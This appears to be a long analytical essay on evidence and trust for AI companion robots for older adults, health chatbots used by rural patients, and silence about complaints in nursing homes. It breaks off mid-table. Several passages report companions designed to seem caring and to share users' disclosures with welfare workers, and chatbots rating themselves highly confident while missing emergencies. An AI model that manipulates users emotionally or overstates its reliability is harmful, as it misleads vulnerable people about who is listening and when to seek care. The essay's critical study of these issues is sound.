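Broadbent and colleagues, some of whom work for ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, say that a user's trust in ElliQ can be classified by how often, how consistently and how deeply the person talks to it. But these measure reliance, and people with nobody else to talk to may chat with ElliQ all day even if they don't trust it. Users most need accurate beliefs about whether a companion remembers them, will call for help, and cares about them.

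Memory is the easiest capability for users to test. A Maryland woman told AARP in *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* that her ElliQ robot remembers her cat's name. She would notice if it forgot. But remembering the cat's name is poor evidence that the robot has recorded a change to her prescription. ElliQ's software also changes every three to four weeks, and *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* notes that outsiders can't tell how it learns from users because the software is proprietary.

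Emergencies are so rare that daily use teaches people almost nothing about how well a device handles them. In a hypothetical case, if a device notices 90% of falls, its internet connection works 95% of the time, and somebody answers the phone 70% of the time, help will be on its way after about 60% of falls. A user who has heard a punctual medication reminder every morning for two years could easily assume the figure is close to 100%. The widow ElliQ helped was able to call out, but an unconscious person could not have done that. Overtrust could lead someone to stop wearing an alarm pendant, or to tell a neighbour not to bother with a daily call. An agency could correct it with a monthly drill in which the user calls for help and everyone sees who answers.

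Users can't tell from using a companion whether it cares about them, because its makers designed it to seem caring. Believing that it does can still affect what they disclose, since people tell those who love them things they would not tell an official. Kim says users agree beforehand that Hyodol may share certain health recordings with welfare workers. Someone who has come to think of the doll as a grandchild may not have that agreement in mind when she admits to skipping meals. Sharing this with welfare workers may well be in her interest, but she is still mistaken about who is listening. Believing that a companion cares is even riskier with commercial apps that pressure users to stay.

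### Do companions reduce loneliness?

Most of the favourable evidence comes from asking people how they feel before and after they get a device. Jung and colleagues followed 278 people in parts of South Korea with few doctors. Their average age was 81, and 93% lived alone. After about six months with a Hyodol companion doll, their average loneliness score had fallen from 44.0 to 41.3 on a scale from 20 to 80, and they reported fewer symptoms of depression. But the study had no comparison group, and participants also received home care and remote mental health interviews, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the doll. The 14 people whom clinicians diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms did not improve significantly on either measure.

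The figures for ElliQ are weaker evidence. Partners of the robot's maker asked 278 users to take a survey. Of the 173 who answered, 80% said they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. Those who answered had used it on more days than those who didn't. Depending on how the others felt, the share among all 278 could be from 50% to 87%. The robot also presented the survey, which may have encouraged polite answers. New York's widely repeated "95% reduction in loneliness" comes from 107 people who had kept ElliQ for at least 30 days, so it leaves out anyone who gave up sooner. The figure probably means that 95% of them reported feeling less lonely, not that loneliness fell by 95%.

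In *Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression* (2026), Korean researchers compared 30 older people who lived alone with a care robot and 30 who lived alone without one. Zhang and Qin report that the robot group improved significantly more on social isolation, loneliness and depression over two months. In interviews, users credited the robot's company, the return of a daily routine and greater confidence in themselves. The comparison group makes this better evidence than a before-and-after study because it helps show what would have happened without the robot, but only random assignment can fully separate the robot's effect from selection. If the robots went to people who wanted one, or whom welfare staff thought suitable, the two groups may have differed from the start.

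*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a Japanese trial that randomly assigned 73 lonely people who lived alone either to four weeks with a small talking robot called BOCCO emo or to no robot. Among the 68 who finished, loneliness fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 without it, on a scale from 20 to 80. The difference of about three points is modest, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 5.9. Contact with friends and relatives hardly changed in either group over the four weeks.

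However, human operators wrote BOCCO emo's replies, working in shifts around the clock. The trial had no group with AI-written replies, and some participants said the conversation felt authentic because people were behind it. It is therefore doubtful that the result extends to robots that run on AI, although Murayama and Takase think it probably does because users of both kinds describe similar experiences. The result may show that lonely people benefit from kind messages from strangers, whatever device reads them out.

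Two reviews that pooled earlier studies appear to disagree. Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, found that loneliness fell by about a third of a standard deviation across ten studies. But the review compared people only with their own earlier scores, and lonely people who join a study may feel better later whether or not they get a robot. Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, included only randomised trials and found a small benefit for depression but no significant effect on loneliness. Only three of those trials measured loneliness, with 201 people in all, and the interval runs from a very large benefit to a large harm. This is too little evidence to conclude that companions don't reduce loneliness.

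Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a study that points towards harm. The study surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and 244 of the users also shared their chats. Among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, heavy users had lower well-being, and the link was strongest for those who came mainly for companionship. People who were more willing to share sensitive personal matters with the chatbot also had lower well-being.

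Hyodol users showed the opposite pattern. Depression scores fell by 4.7 points out of 15 among those who started the most conversations with the doll, compared with 1.0 among those who started the fewest. Neither finding shows what effect the conversations had. Unhappiness may lead people with few friends to use Character.AI, and older people may chat more with Hyodol because their mood is already improving. The products and the users' ages also differ, so the conversations could have partly caused both results.

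The effect of a companion also depends on what it replaces. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites one study in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube and about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another, daily texting with an AI companion helped less than daily texting with a randomly assigned person, although the human pairs had first met briefly. A trial that compares a robot with no intervention can show whether the robot helps people who would otherwise have nothing, but it doesn't help an agency choose between buying robots and paying for a telephone befriending scheme.

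Agencies could produce much better evidence at little cost. They often have fewer devices than applicants, so they could run a randomised trial by drawing lots for the devices and surveying everyone who applied. New York planned to hand out 834 robots in its first programme, more than the total number of participants in all eight trials in Gou and colleagues' review.

Other studies examine only whether older people would accept a companion. *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026) reports on 17 Londoners who tried a robot in focus groups and eight patients in Osaka with mild cognitive impairment who had one at home for a week. Participants saw its value for lonely people, but raised problems with slow replies and turn-taking and worried that it would replace human contact. According to Zhang and Qin, a later version replied faster and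 sounded more natural, but users' ratings of its companionship barely changed.

### The dispute over deception

In 2002, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued against robot companions, which at the time were toy dogs. He claimed that people gain much from a robot pet only by deluding themselves about what it is, and that they have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately. In his view, makers who encourage the delusion do wrong even if it makes the owner happier. The argument is strong because people want to be loved, not just to feel loved. A widow who discovered that her husband had only pretended to be fond of her would feel she had lost something, even though she had enjoyed their evenings together.

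The robotics researchers Amanda and Noel Sharkey put more weight on consequences. In 2012 they accepted that robots could help older people, but warned that robots could also deceive them, infantilise them and reduce their contact with other people. The loss of contact is the most serious worry, because a doll that keeps someone cheerful may reassure their family that they don't need a visit. Walter Boot, a psychologist who studies ageing, told Mikhail that losing visits would mean losing someone who can see that something in the house needs repair or that the person looks ill.

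Defenders of the robots reply that the comfort is real and that most users aren't fooled. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower who has had ElliQ for about four years, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that "you feel like a dummy at first" talking to it, but that it comes to feel like having somebody living with you, even though he knows exactly what it is. The widow who fell wondered whether she could have got through months of grief without ElliQ. The philosopher John Danaher argues that a robot's outward show of feeling need not count as deception, and that hiding an ability it does have is worse. On that view, Hyodol's show of affection matters less than whether its users realise that it sends reports to the welfare centre.

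An important question is whether the comfort depends on a false belief. Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design had 140 people aged 60 to 89 talk to their chatbot, Ami Chat. According to 凤凰网's *研究发现：老年群体更看重AI陪伴聊天机器人的真实感* (2026), a Chinese news report, participants were more willing to use it if it seemed genuine and talking to it felt like talking to a friend. But once the researchers controlled for how close the conversation felt, participants who saw the chatbot as more human were less willing to use it. Asian Scientist's article on the study is titled *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026). The study measured willingness to use the chatbot, not comfort, but it suggests that an honest companion would not drive users away.

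The Japanese trial gives Sparrow some support. Participants valued knowing that a person had written the robot's words, so people do seem to care whether they are hearing from a person. Comfort from a machine may still be worth having, even if it is worth less than comfort from a person.

Defenders can add that people with nobody else would have no company without the doll. This justifies giving them a doll, but not every line the company writes for it. The company could replace "I waited for you all day" with a cheerful welcome and an offer of music, and the user would still have company. The existing line may also do harm if a user cuts short an afternoon with friends because she feels guilty about leaving the doll alone. The company could measure the line's effect by giving a randomly chosen half of new users a doll without it.

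### When the user forgets what the device is

The defence that users know what they are talking to stops holding as their memory declines. On the day a welfare worker delivers the doll, a woman may understand that it is a machine and that the welfare centre will receive her answers. Two years later, she may believe the doll is a hungry child who lives with her. The explanation she was given when she signed the consent form then no longer protects her.

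Cognitive decline also removes her means of checking what a companion tells her. If she has forgotten whether she took her tablets, for example, she can't tell whether the companion is right when it says she did. She will probably rely on it more as she becomes less able to calibrate her trust.

Repeating the disclosure every morning could remind a woman that her grandchild is a doll, but it could also upset her each time. A device can instead make its nature visible all the time. ElliQ's lamp-like shape helps show that it is a machine, while Hyodol's childlike shape and requests for snacks make it harder to tell. There is little evidence on which approach works best, because research has mostly left out people with cognitive impairment. Murayama and Takase excluded them, as did the review by Satake, Costello and colleagues, and the Osaka study included only eight, for a week.

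People can make some decisions about sharing their information while they are still well. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (LaRubbio, Grba and Freed, 2025) describes a study in which older people looked at storyboards of AI assistants that might share information with their families. They wanted to keep control of the assistant for as long as possible, and wanted it to share more with others if their health declined. An agency could ask each new user who should receive what information, and at what point.

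Somebody then has to notice when that point arrives. NCOA advises families to check regularly how an older person is using a companion and whether they are becoming too attached. If the person has no family, the welfare worker who delivered the device could ask her at each visit what the device is, who else hears what she tells it, and what will happen if she falls. If she can no longer answer, the agency should turn off the device's spoken requests for food or company, tell the people she named, and arrange a way for her to get help without having to remember how to call for it.

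## Rural patients who ask a chatbot because no doctor is near

Rural patients usually find a chatbot on their own. Someone who lives hours from a doctor can ask it whether a tight chest needs attention, then has to decide whether to make the journey. Few patients know enough medicine to check the answer. Most studies of these chatbots compare them with doctors, search engines or an answer key, so it is unclear how much they help people who would otherwise go without medical advice.

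### How many people have no doctor to ask

The most widely quoted figure comes from *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It reports that people in American "hospital deserts" sent ChatGPT more than 580,000 health messages a week in late 2025. OpenAI defines a hospital desert as anywhere more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital.

The figure counts messages, not people, and one worried parent can send twenty in an evening. It includes people 40 minutes from a hospital who may have a family doctor in town, and leaves out people who live beside a hospital but can't afford it. OpenAI's state-by-state counts for a sample month add up to only about 555,000, so either one of the figures is mislabelled or the state counts cover only part of the traffic.

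OpenAI also reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. But a clinic open those hours on weekdays is closed for 73% of the week, so the figure doesn't show that people ask ChatGPT because the clinic is closed.

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults and found that 32% had asked AI for health information in the past year. Of these, 65% said a major reason was wanting a quick answer, 19% that they couldn't afford to see a provider, and 18% that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Each of the last two groups is about 6% of all adults, and some people probably belong to both, so together they make up between 6% and 12%. The margin of error is wide because only 458 of those polled had used AI for health information.

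Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports on a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. Among recent users, 16% had turned to AI because they couldn't access a provider, and 14% because they couldn't pay for a visit. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) adds that 27% said they did not want to pay for a visit, almost twice the share who said they couldn't.

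Many users can see a doctor, but not easily. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) describes an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week and asks chatbots whether an ailment is worth taking time off for. It also describes a film director in Los Angeles who has doctors in her husband's family and considers a chatbot too risky.

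Both polls break these reasons down by age and income, not by distance from a doctor. In KFF's poll, 38% of users under 30 said a major reason was that they didn't have a provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Rural populations are older than average, so many of the people who ask AI because they can't see a doctor may be young and poor rather than far from one.

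Gallup also found that 14% of recent users had skipped a medical visit because of what AI told them. Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million adults, although recent users are a quarter of US adults, and 14% of that group is closer to 9 million. Most of these people presumably could have made the visit, so they weren't strictly without an alternative to AI.

### Need without trust

Poor access to care does not by itself make rural patients trust AI. KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* describes interviews with six people in Hot Springs, South Dakota, a town of about 3,400 where residents drive at least an hour for advanced care. They said the biggest problem with rural health care was its cost or the long waits caused by staff shortages, but several didn't want AI. One woman said she accepted it for some things, "but for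 personal healthcare — no". Another wears a smartwatch but has no time to chat with AI every day. A heavy equipment operator was more open, and suggested that AI could remind nursing home staff when residents need care.

Six people are too few to represent rural America, and Hot Springs has two hospitals, so these residents have more alternatives than someone with no clinic. They were also mostly discussing tools they hadn't yet needed. Motivated trust might appear only once a person is ill at night and has nobody else to ask. Still, the interviews are evidence against the idea that poor access alone makes people trust AI.

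The national polls also show people using AI without trusting it. In Gallup's survey, 34% of recent users distrusted AI health information, 33% trusted it, and only 4% trusted it strongly. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount for health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. Gallup offered a neutral answer, which a third of people chose, and this probably explains much of the difference between the two polls. KFF's gap between users and non-users could arise because using AI builds trust or because people who already trust AI are more likely to use it. Comparing users who have a doctor with users who don't would be a better test of motivated trust.

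Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal agency in charge of the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, has said that "AI-based avatars" are the best way to help some rural communities get mental health care. States are spending part of a $50 billion federal rural health fund on AI. Congress created the fund to soften the effects of a law that is expected to cut Medicaid spending by more than $900 billion over ten years.

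*Solidarity or Segregation?* (Barnhart, Comerci and colleagues, 2026) warns that chatbots could make rural needs look met and so delay investment in clinics and staff. The state plans that KFF Health News reviewed don't yet support this concern. Most of the AI in them would help clinics with paperwork or suggest diagnoses to clinicians, although Kentucky will explore chatbots that coach patients. But many states plan to track only how widely providers adopt AI, which, as with hospital interpreting software, doesn't show that patients are better off. Researchers published only 26 peer-reviewed studies of AI in rural health care between 2010 and April 2025, and few examined outcomes.

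### Good models and poor conversations

The best-known trial of chatbots for patients appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. DHInsights' *Are AI chatbots worth it when patients aren't getting the right answers?* (2026) describes how researchers wrote ten medical scenarios with help from doctors, who agreed on the right course of action for each. They gave the scenarios to 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and asked what might be wrong with the person in each scenario and what that person should do. Participants used either one of three chatbots, chosen at random, or their usual source. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in April or May 2024.

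When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as people using the models, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which means they named one about 48% of the time.

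Much of the loss happened in the conversation. People left out symptoms and struggled to pick the right answer from what the chatbot told them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per scenario, of which 34% were correct, while participants listed 1.33 afterwards. Many participants probably saw a correct answer but didn't list it.

Andrew Bean, one of the study's researchers, says in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) that people "don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model". *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (The New York Times, 2026) reprints GPT-4o's replies to two participants who described the same life-threatening headache. One wrote that it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, with a stiff neck, and GPT-4o told them to seek emergency care. The other participant's wording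 led it to suggest a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark room, whereas a doctor would have asked whether the pain came on suddenly.

A second study, also in *Nature Medicine*, used written cases instead of conversations to test triage, which means deciding how soon a patient needs care and where. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave 60 cases to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for health questions, launched in January 2026. They ran each case in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a relative had played down the symptoms, and collected 960 answers. The chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately.

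The chatbot recommended less urgent care than was needed in 52% of emergencies. This figure, widely repeated in news reports, comes from 33 of 64 answers about only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot made no such errors in a separate set of 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke. It was also too cautious in 65% of the cases that needed only home care, mostly by recommending a scheduled visit.

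In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on one variant of each of the same 60 cases. With the original instructions, the models underrated the urgency of the emergencies 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might put them and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. But in every one of these "misses", the model told the patient to get care that same day, which the scoring counted as the 24-to-48-hour level. The doctor who checked a sample of 23 answers rated 20 as safe and disagreed that the asthma case had to go straight to the emergency department.

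The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often current chatbots tell people with emergencies to stay home. But the difference between "today" and "now" matters more to a patient with a five-hour drive, who might reasonably take "today" to mean they can leave in the afternoon.

### Results on newer models

Later tests have found fewer missed emergencies, but they used different cases, so part of the improvement may come from easier questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. Among each model's 50 high-risk answers, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* reports that a purpose-built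 health assistant underestimated the urgency of 6.9% of 406 urgent simulated cases, above the limit its developers had set.

The difficulty with conversation also seems fixable. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One let the user lead, as most chatbots do, while the other four kept asking questions before listing possible diagnoses. The versions that asked questions were about 28% more accurate on average. Their lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, though the doctors couldn't ask their own questions.

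The accuracy figures for SymptomAI come only from participants who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, because the researchers needed a diagnosis to compare with the chatbot's list. The figures therefore exclude people who couldn't see a clinician, who may describe their symptoms differently or be sicker by the time they ask.

Ordinary chatbots still tend to give advice before asking questions. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases that revealed the patient's details in stages. When the right next step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of answers took that step, even when the models were instructed to be brief, safe and focused on action. Some of the other answers probably did contain a question, but buried it under other advice. For example, when a person said only that they felt dizzy, ChatGPT-5.5 told them to sit down, listed more than a dozen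 reasons to call an ambulance, went through possible causes, and asked its questions at the end, where a dizzy person may never reach them.

Patients can't rely on a chatbot's tone to tell a bad answer from a good one. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the models, when asked, rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they missed an emergency.

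### Compared with what?

Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California San Francisco, told Riddle that chatbot advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than advice from a second cousin. The trial with 1,298 people can't confirm that it is better than nothing, because nobody in the trial had to go without information. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that most of the control group used Google or another search engine.

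The control group is more like rural patients than it might seem, since anyone who can open a chatbot can also open a search engine. The trial suggests that in 2024, a patient with access to both would have done about as well using the search engine. Search engines now often put an AI summary above their results, so the two options have become harder to separate. Even if a chatbot is no better than a search engine, it could still be much better than no help at all.

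In this invented example, one in 20 people with a certain symptom has a serious illness, which does 400 points of harm if untreated and none if a doctor treats it in time. Seeing the doctor counts as 1 point of harm for a patient who lives nearby and 10 for one who lives hours away. A chatbot tells 90% of the seriously ill and 10% of the others to see the doctor. The table shows the average harm per patient.

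| What the patient does | Doctor nearby | Doctor hours away | No way to reach a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes | 1 | 10 | not possible |
| Never goes | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Follows the chatbot | 2.1 | 3.4 | 20 |

A patient who lives near a doctor is better off going regardless of the chatbot's advice, but one who lives hours away is much better off following that advice than always going or always staying home. An equally accurate search engine would help just as much, and a trial comparing the two would find no difference. A patient who can't reach a doctor at all gains nothing from advice on whether to go, however accurate it is.

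Unnecessary referrals also matter more for patients who live far from a doctor. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat them as the less serious error because they mainly add to the demand for care. If the chatbot in the example referred 65% of the harmless cases instead of 10%, the nearby patient's expected loss would rise only from 2.1 to 2.7. The remote patient's would rise from 3.4 to 8.6, almost as high as if the patient always made the trip. ChatGPT Health's actual unnecessary referrals are less damaging than this because they were mostly for scheduled visits, which a patient can combine with other errands.

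Studies in Kenya come closer to comparing AI with the care people actually get. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients mostly see clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients but are not doctors. Its AI Consult tool reads the officer's notes during a visit and flags possible mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Visits with the tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, ran the study jointly.

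A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better with the tool. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the trial covered nearly 10,000 visits at 16 clinics and used GPT-4o for the checking. One officer credited the tool with helping her catch a baby's possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. According to ReachMD, record-keeping and treatment plans improved, but treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it. With about 5,000 visits in each group and so few failures, the trial could easily have missed a real fall from 2.0% to 1.7%.

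Every patient in both groups saw a clinician, so these results don't show what a chatbot does for someone without one. The clinical officer could examine the baby, hear the murmur and overrule the software. But the results do show that fewer errors on paper may not measurably improve health, so a rural chatbot's triage score is weak evidence that it helps its users.

To test this directly, researchers would enrol people who live far from a clinic and randomly assign each person a chatbot, a phone number for a nurse, or a printed guide to danger signs. They would then count late arrivals at hospital, wasted journeys and deaths in each group. A state could pay for this with its share of the rural health money and start in places where it can't yet afford nurses for everyone.

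### When the advice is to see a doctor

When a chatbot tells a patient to see a doctor they can't reach, the patient learns only that the problem may be serious and still has to decide what to do now.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the chatbot recommended a different level of urgency when patients mentioned having no insurance, no transport or no time off work. The recommendations did not change significantly, although the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The urgency should stay the same, because an asthma attack is no milder for someone without a car, but the plan for getting care should change. The test scored only urgency, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot gave these patients advice they could follow.

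The free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected are a better example to follow. About 60% made the advice depend on something the patient could check or watch for. When a person with diabetes described the symptoms of ketoacidosis, the advice was to test glucose and ketones now, get care today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. This tells the patient what the danger is and when to stop waiting. But a patient without a meter is in effect being told to travel. A chatbot with this information could first help them find a meter, perhaps at a pharmacy or from a neighbour with diabetes, without delaying the journey if none is close.

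How long a patient can safely wait depends on the distance to help, so a chatbot has to ask how far away it is. Suppose treatment must begin within six hours of a warning sign. A patient ten minutes from a hospital has almost six hours to see whether the sign passes, but a patient five hours away has one hour. If the weather might close the road, the second patient should leave before the sign appears.

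The answer also has to name someone the patient can reach, such as an ambulance service, a nurse's phone line, a doctor by video, or a pharmacist by phone. DHInsights recommends having experienced clinicians available outside normal hours so that patients always have a human to ask. For a patient who can't travel, this fallback changes the last column of the table, because a clinician on the phone can sometimes prescribe treatment or send help. Whether a chatbot has a duty to know which of these services exist nearby is part of a wider question about referring people to help they can't reach.

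Current chatbots often leave out some of the advice patients need while they wait to see a doctor. *Large language models for late-life depression* measured "safety-netting", which means telling patients what to watch for and what to do if they get worse. ChatGPT's answers were complete in 73% of the relevant cases, Gemini's in 63% and the Chinese chatbot Doubao's in 50%. Incomplete advice matters more for patients who won't see a doctor soon, because they may have no other guidance.

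Simple instruments can give patients an independent check on a chatbot's advice. OpenAI describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, had suddenly lost vision, which the family attributed to tiredness. ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. The mother measured her blood pressure, found it was high, and went to hospital. Companies tend to publicise their successes, but the blood pressure cuff would have been just as useful if ChatGPT had been wrong.

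Measurements can also falsely reassure people. Adding test results and vital signs raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 55% to 78% but did not reduce missed emergencies. In the asthma case, the chatbot's response identified a worrying carbon dioxide level but dismissed it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A useful answer would therefore list the danger signs that mean the patient should seek care in person, regardless of the instrument's reading.

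Questions about medicine are harder because accurate information can help someone do something risky. Barnhart and colleagues imagine a patient who can't afford their prescription and asks what happens if they miss a dose. If the chatbot truthfully says that missing one dose is low risk, the patient may start skipping doses regularly. They present this as an expected risk rather than a measured one. If the chatbot refused to answer, the patient still couldn't afford the medicine and might skip doses anyway, without knowing which ones are dangerous to miss. A better reply would answer the question, explain how the risk grows with repeated missed doses, and ask whether cost is the problem, since a cheaper version may exist.

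Barnhart and colleagues point out that people with a doctor have someone who may catch a chatbot's mistake. In KFF's poll, 58% of those who asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a provider. The others learn about the chatbot's accuracy mainly from whether they recover, and most people recover whatever advice they get. In the invented example, the chatbot fails to send a seriously ill person for care in one of every 200 cases. A patient who asked about such a symptom every month would go almost 17 years on average before a miss, and by then would have good reason to trust the chatbot.

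A health service that offers a chatbot could have a nurse phone a random sample of the patients the chatbot told to wait. The service would learn how often that advice was wrong, and some patients would get help in time.

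## Nursing home complaints and why dependent people stay silent

A nurse who phones a random sample of patients finds bad advice that nobody has complained about, but most services don't make such calls. They learn about their failures mainly from complaints, and people hesitate to complain about someone they depend on. The best-documented example is the nursing home, where the aide a resident wants to report may be the one who gets her out of bed the next morning.

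A nursing home resident's alternative is usually another nearby home with a free bed, if there is one. She can tell when her pills are late, but often not when the dose is wrong. She doesn't choose which aide comes to her room, and when something goes wrong, she may have to complain to the people responsible.

### What residents and ombudsmen report

Reed, Robison and Smith (2009), in *The Connecticut Long Term Care Ombudsman Program*, asked 150 people in 57 nursing homes and other supported housing whether they worried about retaliation if they reported a complaint or concern. Of the 95 who lived in nursing homes, 22 (23%) said they did and about 70% said they didn't. In assisted living, where people generally need less hands-on care, 13% said they worried.

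The sample doesn't support applying the 23% to nursing home residents in general, though later reports cite it that way. The researchers recruited participants through the homes' own staff and through ombudsmen, officials who visit care homes and take up residents' complaints. Residents who know an ombudsman may have more grievances than most, or more confidence. Staff may have suggested residents who seemed content, and residents who are afraid of staff have good reason to deny it to a visitor the staff sent. The survey also left out people who could not express themselves. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower, and even a random sample of 95 would only narrow it to between about 16% and 33%.

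Among residents who had been in their home for more than two years, 26% worried, compared with 13% of those who had been there less than a year. Perhaps they learn to be afraid, but the newer group had only 24 people, about three of whom worried.

Reed and colleagues also interviewed seven residents at length. One woman recalled that soon after she moved in, an aide threatened to leave her alone on the toilet if she cried. She didn't report it, and later regretted her silence. Another said retaliation could be as slight as an unanswered call bell, or a food tray that now comes last instead of first. Retaliation like this is hard to prove. *Advocacy in Long-Term Care* (2024), a guide for the US National Center on Elder Abuse, notes that the cause may be understaffing instead, and advises residents to check whether their treatment changed after they complained.

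In *They Make You Pay* (Long Term Care Community Coalition, 2023), the gerontologist Eilon Caspi analyzes 100 inspection reports from nursing homes in 30 states. In one Florida home, a resident told an inspector that staff punished complaints by delaying care or spoiling meals. She asked the inspector to come back later because staff were lingering at the door. In another home, a resident who was afraid of a rough aide asked other staff to put her to bed early and waited nearly a week before telling the home.

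These reports show how retaliation happens but not how common it is. Caspi started with 835 reports that contained some form of the word "retaliation" and chose 100 with enough compelling detail. The reports also include only cases that came to an inspector's attention, so they leave out residents who stayed silent and had nobody else report for them. The Long Term Care Community Coalition cites a 2000 survey in Atlanta, in which 44% of residents who had seen another resident abused did not report it, half of them because they feared retaliation.

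For *A Bridge Over Scary Water*, Caspi (2024) also interviewed 50 ombudsman staff from 32 states about how they deal with this fear. Many called it common and harmful. The staff had 12 years' experience on average, but Caspi interviewed no residents, and he asked state offices to pick staff who had handled many such cases. Connecticut's ombudsman programme paid for the project, in which Caspi argues that ombudsmen need more funding.

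One state official who declined to take part wrote, "We don't get any complaints of fear of retaliation." The lack of complaints is weak evidence that residents aren't afraid. Residents who fear retaliation are unlikely to file a complaint about it, and the national system that records ombudsmen's cases has a code for retaliation but none for fear of it.

### Leaving and complaining

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a worsening service by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining or otherwise pressing for change, which he called voice. He later explained that he had treated exit as generally easy, unless people feel loyal, and voice as typically difficult because it takes time, effort and sometimes money. For a nursing home resident, exit is difficult too, and voice carries the added risk of retaliation.

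Being able to leave a nursing home makes complaining safer, even for a resident who never leaves. Suppose a resident's pills keep arriving late. A complaint has a 30% chance of fixing this, which is worth 50 points to her, and a 10% chance of provoking retaliation, which would be a loss of 200. On average, she gains 15 points and loses 20 by complaining, so she keeps quiet. Now suppose she could move to another home, at a loss of 60 points. She would move if staff retaliated, so her average loss from complaining falls to 6 points, and the complaint is worth making.

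In this example, retaliation follows only one complaint in ten, yet that is enough to silence her. Fear of retaliation can therefore be much more common than retaliation itself. In *Relatives' experiences with abuse and neglect in Norwegian nursing homes*, most relatives feared giving staff negative feedback, but only a few said care had become worse as a result. One of Caspi's ombudsmen also thought retaliation was rarer than people believe. Many of the Norwegian relatives had complained despite their fear, which is some evidence that the fear is exaggerated. But people who strongly expect retaliation may never complain, and so never find out whether they were right.

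Being able to leave also gives people's complaints more influence, according to a summary of Hirschman's argument in the Canadian magazine Policy Options. One of the Connecticut residents, a man with a spinal cord injury, had a limited version of this option. He could not leave the home, but he refused all pills and treatment from a nurse who he felt had lied to him, and he contacted the ombudsman. The home couldn't let the refusals continue, and the nurse eventually left.

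Complaining may be the only way for people who can't leave to improve things, but according to EHL Insights, captive customers often complain by warning other people about the company, which may never hear of it. Captivity is also only one influence on fear. Caspi's ombudsmen tended to think residents were more afraid in urban homes than in rural ones, although rural residents presumably have fewer other homes to move to.

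### How silence distorts complaint figures

A provider hears about a failure only if it happens, the user notices it, and the user reports it. The reported failure rate is therefore

true failure rate × chance of noticing × chance of reporting.

The table uses invented numbers. In every row, the service fails 10% of the time.

| Users | Chance of noticing | Chance of reporting | Reported failure rate |
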